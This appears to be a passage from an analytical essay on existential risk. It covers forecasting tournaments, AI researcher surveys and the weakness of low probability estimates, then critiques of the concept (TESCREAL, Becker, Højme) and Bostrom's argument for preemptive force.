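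Another indirect argument starts from the fact that we see no sign of aliens. If life often arose on Earth-like planets and went on to settle space, we should probably have noticed. At least one step along the way, called the Great Filter, must therefore be extremely improbable. If that step is behind us, for example the origin of life, the silence is no cause for alarm, but if it is ahead, civilisations like ours nearly always fail. Bostrom thought that what biologists know was consistent with the filter being behind us, so he could infer little about our chances from the argument. He would have been more pessimistic if someone had found life that arose independently on another planet, especially complex life, because that would rule out some of the explanations that place the filter in our past.

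### When the estimate is the weak point

Scientists can calculate a few of these risks, and the answers are often reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such answers deserve less trust than they seem to. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the case where the argument is flawed:

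P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

- from the case where the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ one in a billion
- from the case where it is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

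A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical model suggests that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

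The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to defend, and Ord and colleagues concede that it is generally the more difficult number to evaluate. An argument can be wrong even though its conclusion is right, as when a student makes a mistake and still gets the right answer. If the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument were only one in a million, the total in the example would be two in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. Their reasoning is a good ground for distrusting the estimate of one in a billion, but it doesn't provide a better one.

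More research can help if it doesn't repeat the same assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls back to about two in a billion. Physicists have a similar pair of arguments for the safety of particle accelerators. Current theory rules out the disasters people have imagined, and cosmic rays already cause far more energetic collisions in nature. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where a judge can't redo the physics but can ask who checked it. The paper concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

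For a danger that already looks likely, the correction is trivial and might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. By many estimates, advanced AI and engineered plagues belong in this group, but nobody has a calculation to correct for them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Since doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers must use experts' rough and disputed judgements, and their decisions then depend heavily on which experts they ask.

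### Who gave which number

Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least 25 per cent was a personal opinion, and he set no time frame for it. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six covers existential catastrophe of any kind over the following century. All three figures came from people who had chosen to spend their time on the subject, which few people do if they think the danger is negligible.

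The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to do better. From June to October 2022 it brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and the rest "superforecasters", who had an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these median estimates for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
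|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was six times as likely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone, the question on which historical evidence is least useful.

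The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord:

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% |

Ord's estimates should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters' because he counts other outcomes besides extinction. But that can't explain why he considers engineered pandemics a far greater risk than nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider them a far smaller one. Ord puts the risks from climate change and from other environmental damage at one in 1,000 each, which is ten times his estimate for all natural risks combined.

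The organisers hoped that the experts and superforecasters would persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much in four months, although participants could earn money for good arguments. Some participants blamed the format, since they often waited more than a week for replies to their comments. The groups also differed from the start. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

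The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. Members of the public gave a median chance of extinction of 5 per cent when the researchers asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could change an expert's answer tenfold.

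### Newer figures

The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the newer estimates are about AI. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and found that between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5 per cent. The next round was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The question covered both extinction and any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the estimates are closer to the risk of existential catastrophe than to the risk of extinction alone.

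Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to that round replied. Those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, but the survey probably also missed many people at the leading companies, who now publish less at academic conferences. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had objected to the framing of the extinction question in an earlier round. A leading question could raise the estimates in every round, but it doesn't easily explain why they rose between rounds.

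People closer to the work tend to give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction itself below 10 per cent and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad, so even the members of this group were not all estimating the same event.

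In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, asked a panel about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent.

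Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The top risk was AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. This figure is not comparable with Ord's 10 per cent because the two estimate different things.

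### How far to trust the low forecasts

The superforecasters had a good record, which is normally the best reason to trust a forecaster, but their record on AI has since been poor. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the outcomes of those four an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters had thought there was a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as July 2025.

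In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. The researchers whose median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent in a December 2024 survey also expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years.

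Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The one large error, on a test of cybersecurity skills, was again an underestimate.

These mistakes concern how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill anyone. The 2026 panel gives a rough idea of how much one should matter for the other. Suppose that someone gave rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, accepts the experts' figures and ignores anything between slow and rapid. Their risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is:

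0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.8 per cent

If they now give rapid progress a 60 per cent chance, it becomes:

0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 2 = 6.8 per cent

So the risk more than doubles, but a person who started with a low estimate does not end up with Hubinger's.

Other evidence also suggests that slow timelines were not the main cause of the low forecasts. The tournament participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. They disagreed more about whether to argue from the details of AI or from the general rule that predicted disasters seldom happen. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants held no distinctive view of long-term risk.

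Todd's scoring therefore removes the main reason for deferring to superforecasters about AI, but it does not show that the experts are right about extinction. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent is best treated as a 2022 forecast by people who expected much weaker AI than we now have. Their doubts that a disaster would kill everyone remain untested.

### From probability to priority

The most probable danger is not always the best one to work on. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can change its probability. Effective altruists, who try to find out where money and work do the most good, rank problems by three factors:

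- scale: how much is at stake, here the existential risk that the problem carries
- tractability: what share of that risk people would remove by increasing their efforts by a given proportion
- neglectedness: how little others are doing, and so how large a proportional increase each extra dollar buys

Multiplying the three gives the risk removed per dollar. Take nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and suppose that people spend $5 billion a year on preventing extinction from the first and $1 billion on the second. Suppose also that doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the risk, and that smaller increases work in proportion. A donor with $100 million can then expect:

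| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the budget | 2% | 10% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.2% | 1% |
| Risk removed, by Ord's estimates | 2 in a million | 333 in a million |
| Risk removed, by the superforecasters' | 1.5 in a million | 1 in a million |

The budgets and tractability figures are invented. The donor should clearly choose pandemics under Ord's probabilities, but nuclear war is slightly better under the superforecasters', even though pandemics are five times as neglected in both cases. More accurate spending figures would not settle the choice, because it depends mostly on two probabilities that nobody can measure.

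Neglectedness can also mislead. A problem may attract little money because people have tried and found that nothing works, which makes it look better on neglectedness but worse on tractability. The framework is most useful for preventing the common mistake of assuming that the next dollar should go to the largest risk. Of the 59 people surveyed in February 2026, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on AI systems seizing power themselves. This doesn't necessarily mean they think the danger is smaller; they may think more people are already working on it. However, a critic pointed out that widely read memos at the same gathering had promoted concern about people using AI to seize power.

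### Why officials say "catastrophic"

Funders have openly used this kind of ranking. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and grouped its work on AI and biosecurity under "global catastrophic risks".

Governments have mostly adopted the phrase "global catastrophic risk" too. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess both catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND published the resulting assessment in 2024 as a study of global catastrophic risk. RAND assessed pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets, and concluded that human activity had been raising the overall risk and would probably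 continue to raise it over the coming decade.

Officials have good practical reasons for using the milder word. They can count deaths and dollars, but no agency can measure humanity's lost potential. They answer to people alive now, and thirty years is already a long time for a government to plan ahead. They can also apply existing rules. According to IDM, many risk management frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would normally require someone to reduce it.

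### Where the two rankings differ

Much of the time the choice of word makes little difference to policy. Measures that stop people from building a plague prevent the version that kills a tenth of humanity and the version that kills everyone. The rankings differ when a measure helps against only one of them. Compare two projects:

- a vaccine factory that would save ten million people in a severe pandemic, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, but would be useless against a plague designed to kill everyone
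- a sealed refuge that would keep 5,000 people alive through such a plague, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening

The factory would save an expected one million people now alive and the refuge five, so no ordinary emergency planner would choose the refuge. But if the survivors could rebuild, the refuge would reduce existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point, while the factory would not reduce it at all. By Bostrom's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, that reduction is worth ten trillion lives, provided later centuries are safe enough for those people to exist. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, so the refuge would only just prevent extinction by that definition.

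The two rankings also differ over dangers that would kill few people or none. For example, a planner who counts deaths has no reason to list a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

The newest estimates make the distinction less important for AI. If Hubinger is right that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected loss is more than 800 million people now alive, and AI belongs at or near the top of either list. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right, the expected loss is still about 30 million, which is large for any government, but governments would have to weigh it against ordinary pandemics and wars.

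## The charge that the concept serves an ideology

Some critics focus less on whether these estimates are right than on who benefits when donors and governments act on them. They think the concept of existential risk belongs to a small, well-funded movement that uses it to win support for its own plans. They could be right about the movement even if the danger is real. Some of their evidence counts against the concept, but much of it only against one way of using it or the people who promote it.

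### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists look forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space. The rationalists are an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as one bundle with shared origins.

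Gebru and Torres want to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system designed for a specific task, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that racism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

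Some of these links are easy to confirm. Julian Huxley, who seems to have named transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association and the Oxford institute where much of longtermism took shape. Science and Culture's *As an Approach to Ethics, Longtermerism Makes No Sense* (2026) quotes at length a Salon article in which Torres points to Ord's remark that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy".

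An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who developed the statistics of correlation partly to study heredity, and correlation is still useful. An engineered plague would be just as deadly whoever first warned about it. The origin is more relevant to the word "potential" in the definition of existential risk, because old prejudices could influence which futures people consider best. That possibility justifies examining the values in the definition, but not assuming that they are eugenic.

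The comparison with eugenics also has to account for coercion. The worst eugenic policies had states decide who could have children, often by sterilising people against their will, whereas Bostrom wants people to choose enhancements for themselves. Gebru and Torres count the newer, voluntary kind of eugenics as its second wave. One can object to both waves, but coercion was a large part of what made the first so terrible.

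The grouping also joins people who disagree about technology. Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on the systems that Andreessen wants to speed up. Torres answers, in an article that DAIR cites, that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Many of them do hope for roughly the same future, but a grouping that includes people trying to outlaw AGI does not explain the race to build it very well. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything, and Oliver Habryka, who works on the forum LessWrong, has complained of never having met a cosmist.

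Gebru and Torres reply more convincingly that fear of AGI can drive people to race to build it. Someone who believes that AGI is inevitable, and that careless rivals will otherwise get there first, has a reason to build it themselves. This is a serious objection to one use of the concept of existential risk. But the argument for building AGI depends on the belief that nobody can stop it, which is not part of the concept.

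### Torres's change of side

Torres spent roughly the first decade of an academic career as a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist, and in 2009, writing as Philippe Verdoux, defended transhumanism as the least dangerous path available. The later change of position was smaller than it looks, because Torres was already attacking the belief in progress in 2009 and was pessimistic about human survival. Torres recommended transhumanism then largely because giving up whole fields of technology seemed impossible. Torres has since called for a moratorium on AI development, which rejects that premise, one of the weakest in the earlier argument.

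The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Torres also accuses the TESCREAL movements of "human extinctionist preferences", since many of their members would be content for posthumans or machines to replace us. Yet Torres does not think that extinction would be bad in itself if it happened without violence, for example through falling birth rates. The two positions are consistent if the objection is to a few people imposing our replacement on everyone else. Torres's history with these movements makes the criticism well informed, but it does not show that Torres's current views are more correct than the earlier ones.

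### Safety as a sales pitch

In the draft chapter *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". The chapter offers a more detailed history than most such critiques. Gleiberman argues that by the late 1990s, the Extropians' open enthusiasm for technology had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In a 2002 strategy document, James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and concentrate on making new technologies safe and available to everyone.

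At first transhumanists presented their projects as charity. In 2002 the Singularity Institute, which was then trying to build a friendly superintelligence, asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the hungry. But these appeals still sounded like unrestrained optimism. Gleiberman thinks stressing existential risk worked better because it "inoculated" the movement by admitting the dangers of its project before critics could use them against it. Effective altruists later introduced newcomers first to malaria nets and then to the far future.

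Hughes's document is good evidence that some transhumanists saw talk of safety as useful, but it does not show that they thought the dangers were unreal. It also does not explain where the worry came from, since Bostrom presented his paper in 2001 and Drexler wrote about nanotechnological weapons in 1986, before the Extropy Institute existed.

Committed transhumanists would be unlikely to call for a ban on superintelligent AI if their talk of safety were only a way to make AI more popular. In 2023 Gleiberman wrote that effective altruists considered such a ban wrong-headed. Two years later Yudkowsky, whom Gleiberman's study places among the movement's original thinkers, called for one in his book, though he still hopes for a posthuman future.

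The study makes a stronger case about where the safety work is supposed to lead. Bostrom told an interviewer that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed", and his definition counts never reaching technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A doner who gives money to prevent "existential risk" may not realise that this includes the risk of permanently giving up a technology. This criticism applies to Bostrom's concept itself, but not to a definition that counts only extinction.

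Gleiberman also borrows the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection that writers describe something that might happen, then slide into treating it as something we must prepare for now, which draws attention away from more immediate problems. One of the examples is Bostrom's claim in 2003 that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility of machines more intelligent than humans within fifty years. After the AI progress of the past few years, that claim looks cautious. Nordmann's objection fits other dangers better. For example, in 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked the sudden ways humanity might die out by likelihood. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off came third, above engineered diseases.

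Gleiberman and many others share the concern about emerging technologies but reject transhumanism. Members of Congress did not have to endorse a posthuman future to put existential risk into American law in 2022.

### Becker and his reviewer

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, attacks the same circle in *More Everything Forever* (2025), where he writes of Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists". Technology entrepreneurs did fund this circle. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was a major donor to Bostrom's institute. Two founders of effective altruism led the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business funded until the business collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

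These facts are a reason to check any conclusion that suits the donors, and the fraud raises questions about the judgement of people who took the money, but neither is evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

In *The penalty of Adams*, a review essay in the PhilSci Archive, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) answers Becker. Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, so he is not a neutral judge, and his tone is as hostile as the one he complains of. He argues that no future is possible, including whatever future Becker would prefer, unless people manage existential risks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks survival does not matter, but it does not answer a critic who wants humanity to survive and doubts that this group is helping.

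Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He says that Becker calls superintelligent AI a fantasy but wants regulation to stop companies from building it, and that Becker thinks people will never settle space but worries about how much the attempt will cost. The claims about space are consistent, because people can waste a great deal of money on something impossible. The claims about AI could be too, if the regulation is meant to prevent harm from whatever the companies build while trying.

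They disagree most concretely about Mars. Becker writes that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, you would be better off on Earth than in the base Elon Musk wants to build. Everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars would certainly die once supplies stopped. Ćirković replies that a settlement would need supplies only at first, much as children depend on their parents. Becker could be right about an early base and Ćirković about a much later one. In that case Mars might eventually protect humanity, but not from any danger that arrives in the next few decades.

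Becker argues that most of humanity's problems are social, so more technology will not solve them. Ćirković answers with the novelist Ursula Le Guin's broad definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world", which he takes to cover social solutions too. But calling a tax law technology does not make it easier to pass. Becker's claim is still too simple as an objection to work on existential risk, because preventing an engineered plague takes both treaties and vaccines.

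Ćirković answers the remark about "kept futurists" by pointing out that Becker had a foundation grant for his own book. This shows why the argument from funding is weak, since Tallinn's donations don't refute Bostrom unless the grant also refutes Becker.

The essay also answers the critic Adam Kirsch, whose book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists as people who want "a world without us". Ćirković replies that new forms of life need not replace old ones, since bacteria still flourish some two billion years after more complex cells evolved. He therefore calls it "unsupported nonsense" to argue that because AI is the next step in evolution, it will exterminate us. But humans wiped out the dodo, so the example of bacteria shows only that replacement is not inevitable. The passage is further evidence against treating all these people as one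 movement, since Ćirković defends transhumanism, space settlement and the study of existential risk, yet considers much of the fear of AI close to hysteria.

### Who gets to decide

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at institutes that study existential risk, and they call the study of global catastrophe vital. They criticize the "techno-utopian approach", their name for a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Few people accept all three views, yet Cremer and Kemp argue that this combination has shaped the field's definitions and priorities. They recommend a wider range of researchers and more democratic control over policy.

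The 2022 forecasting tournament gives their complaint some support. Its experts were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meeting, and they gave much higher estimates of extinction risk. This does not show that the movement caused the higher estimates, because people who already fear extinction may be more likely to join it, but officials who consult experts on extinction risk are still hearing from an unusual group.

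Democracy would help more with questions about values than with estimates of risk. The public's estimates of extinction risk vary enormously with the wording of the question, so a vote is a poor way to estimate risks. A citizens' assembly would be much better suited to deciding whether a happy world that never advances has lost something, or how much privacy people should give up for safety, since a philosopher at Oxford has no special authority on those questions.

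Ćirković complains that future people have no say in Kirsch's humanism. This is a difficulty for any such arrangement, because future people could not vote in a citizens' assembly either. But they also do not sit on the boards of research institutes, so their absence is no reason to leave the decision to experts. Cremer and Kemp's argument counts against letting a small group decide for everyone else what humanity's potential is, but it gives no reason to doubt the danger of extinction.

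### Whose survival

In *Whose Survival?*, the philosopher Philip Højme (2019) thinks that actual people disappear from Bostrom's calculations. He draws on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who argued in the 1940s that the Enlightenment had destroyed old myths only to become a myth itself. In their view, it made mathematics an absolute authority and rejected whatever did not fit its general categories. Højme sees the same fault in the arithmetic of future lives and in the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". He also uses Judith Butler's notion of grievable lives, meaning lives whose end would count as a loss. On this view, people who have no secure food or shelter, and nobody to help them if they get into trouble, become ungrievable.

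Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that humanity can survive only by sending a few spacecraft to start a colony elsewhere. He expects the rich and powerful to take most of the seats, as officials and royalty would have taken the places in Cold War bunkers. If their colony lasted and kept humanity's potential intact, there would be no existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, whoever was on board.

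This is true, but the definition is not a rule for handing out seats, and a lottery would satisfy it equally well. The example is more of a problem for maxipok, which does tell people what to choose. Suppose that there is also a way to deflect the asteroid, but only enough time for one plan:

- deflect it: a 90 per cent chance of success, and an expected 0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths
- send 1,000 people away: a 92 per cent chance of a lasting colony, and nearly 8 billion certain deaths

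Maxipok favours the spacecraft because they offer a slightly better chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Almost anyone who cares about the people now alive would deflect the asteroid instead. Bostrom can reply that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and that we have other moral aims. Højme calls that qualification a ruse, but Bostrom's reply to this case depends on it.

Højme also makes the view sound more extreme than it is. He says Parfit's comparison implies that extinction is "infinitely worse" than a disaster that spares a few people, and that we should therefore avoid extinction at all costs. Parfit thought only that the difference was very great, and we can still weigh a very great loss against other things.

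### What vast stakes can excuse

If preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice, people may use it to justify terrible acts, such as worldwide surveillance or war. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a powerful country might have to attack another to prevent an existential catastrophe. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for self-copying robots that could destroy all life are already on the internet, defences against them are much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have the same machine.

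Bostrom would first ask every country to accept temporary limits and inspections, then put pressure on those that refused, and finally use force. He calls a strike in these circumstances "a responsibility that must not be abrogated", even against a country that has not attacked anyone. He would treat the decision to continue without adequate regulation as an act of aggression in itself. He would use force only as a last resort, when doing nothing would very probably lead to catastrophe, and only as far as necessary. He adds that it may be right to compensate the people of the country attacked.

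Few people would object to a strike if all of this were certain, but a government would have to act on intelligence reports. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Bostrom argues that nobody can wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe. But a government that doesn't wait loses the most reliable way of finding out that the reports are wrong.

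The condition that catastrophe be very probable is far stricter than expected value requires. Suppose that a strike would certainly kill one million people. To save more lives than it costs in expectation, it would have to reduce existential risk by more than:

- one in 8,000, counting only the eight billion people now alive
- one in ten billion, counting the 10¹⁶ people in Bostrom's lowest estimate

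No government could tell whether a strike lowered existential risk by one in ten billion or raised it by as much. An attack on a country with nuclear weapons might well raise it. Leaders who wanted a war for other reasons could therefore claim that it would lower the risk, and nobody could prove them wrong. Bostrom himself warned in 2013 that powerful people could exploit talk of existential risk.

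Governments have long used threats to national survival in the same way, so the problem is not peculiar to existential risk. It gets much worse when people multiply tiny probabilities by the number of future lives, but the calculation for present people shows that it remains even when future lives are left out. Expected value therefore needs to be combined with firm rules about evidence and the use of force. Bostrom wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance so that democracies could act decisively. That discussion could also settle who, other than the government that wants to attack, must confirm that the danger is real.
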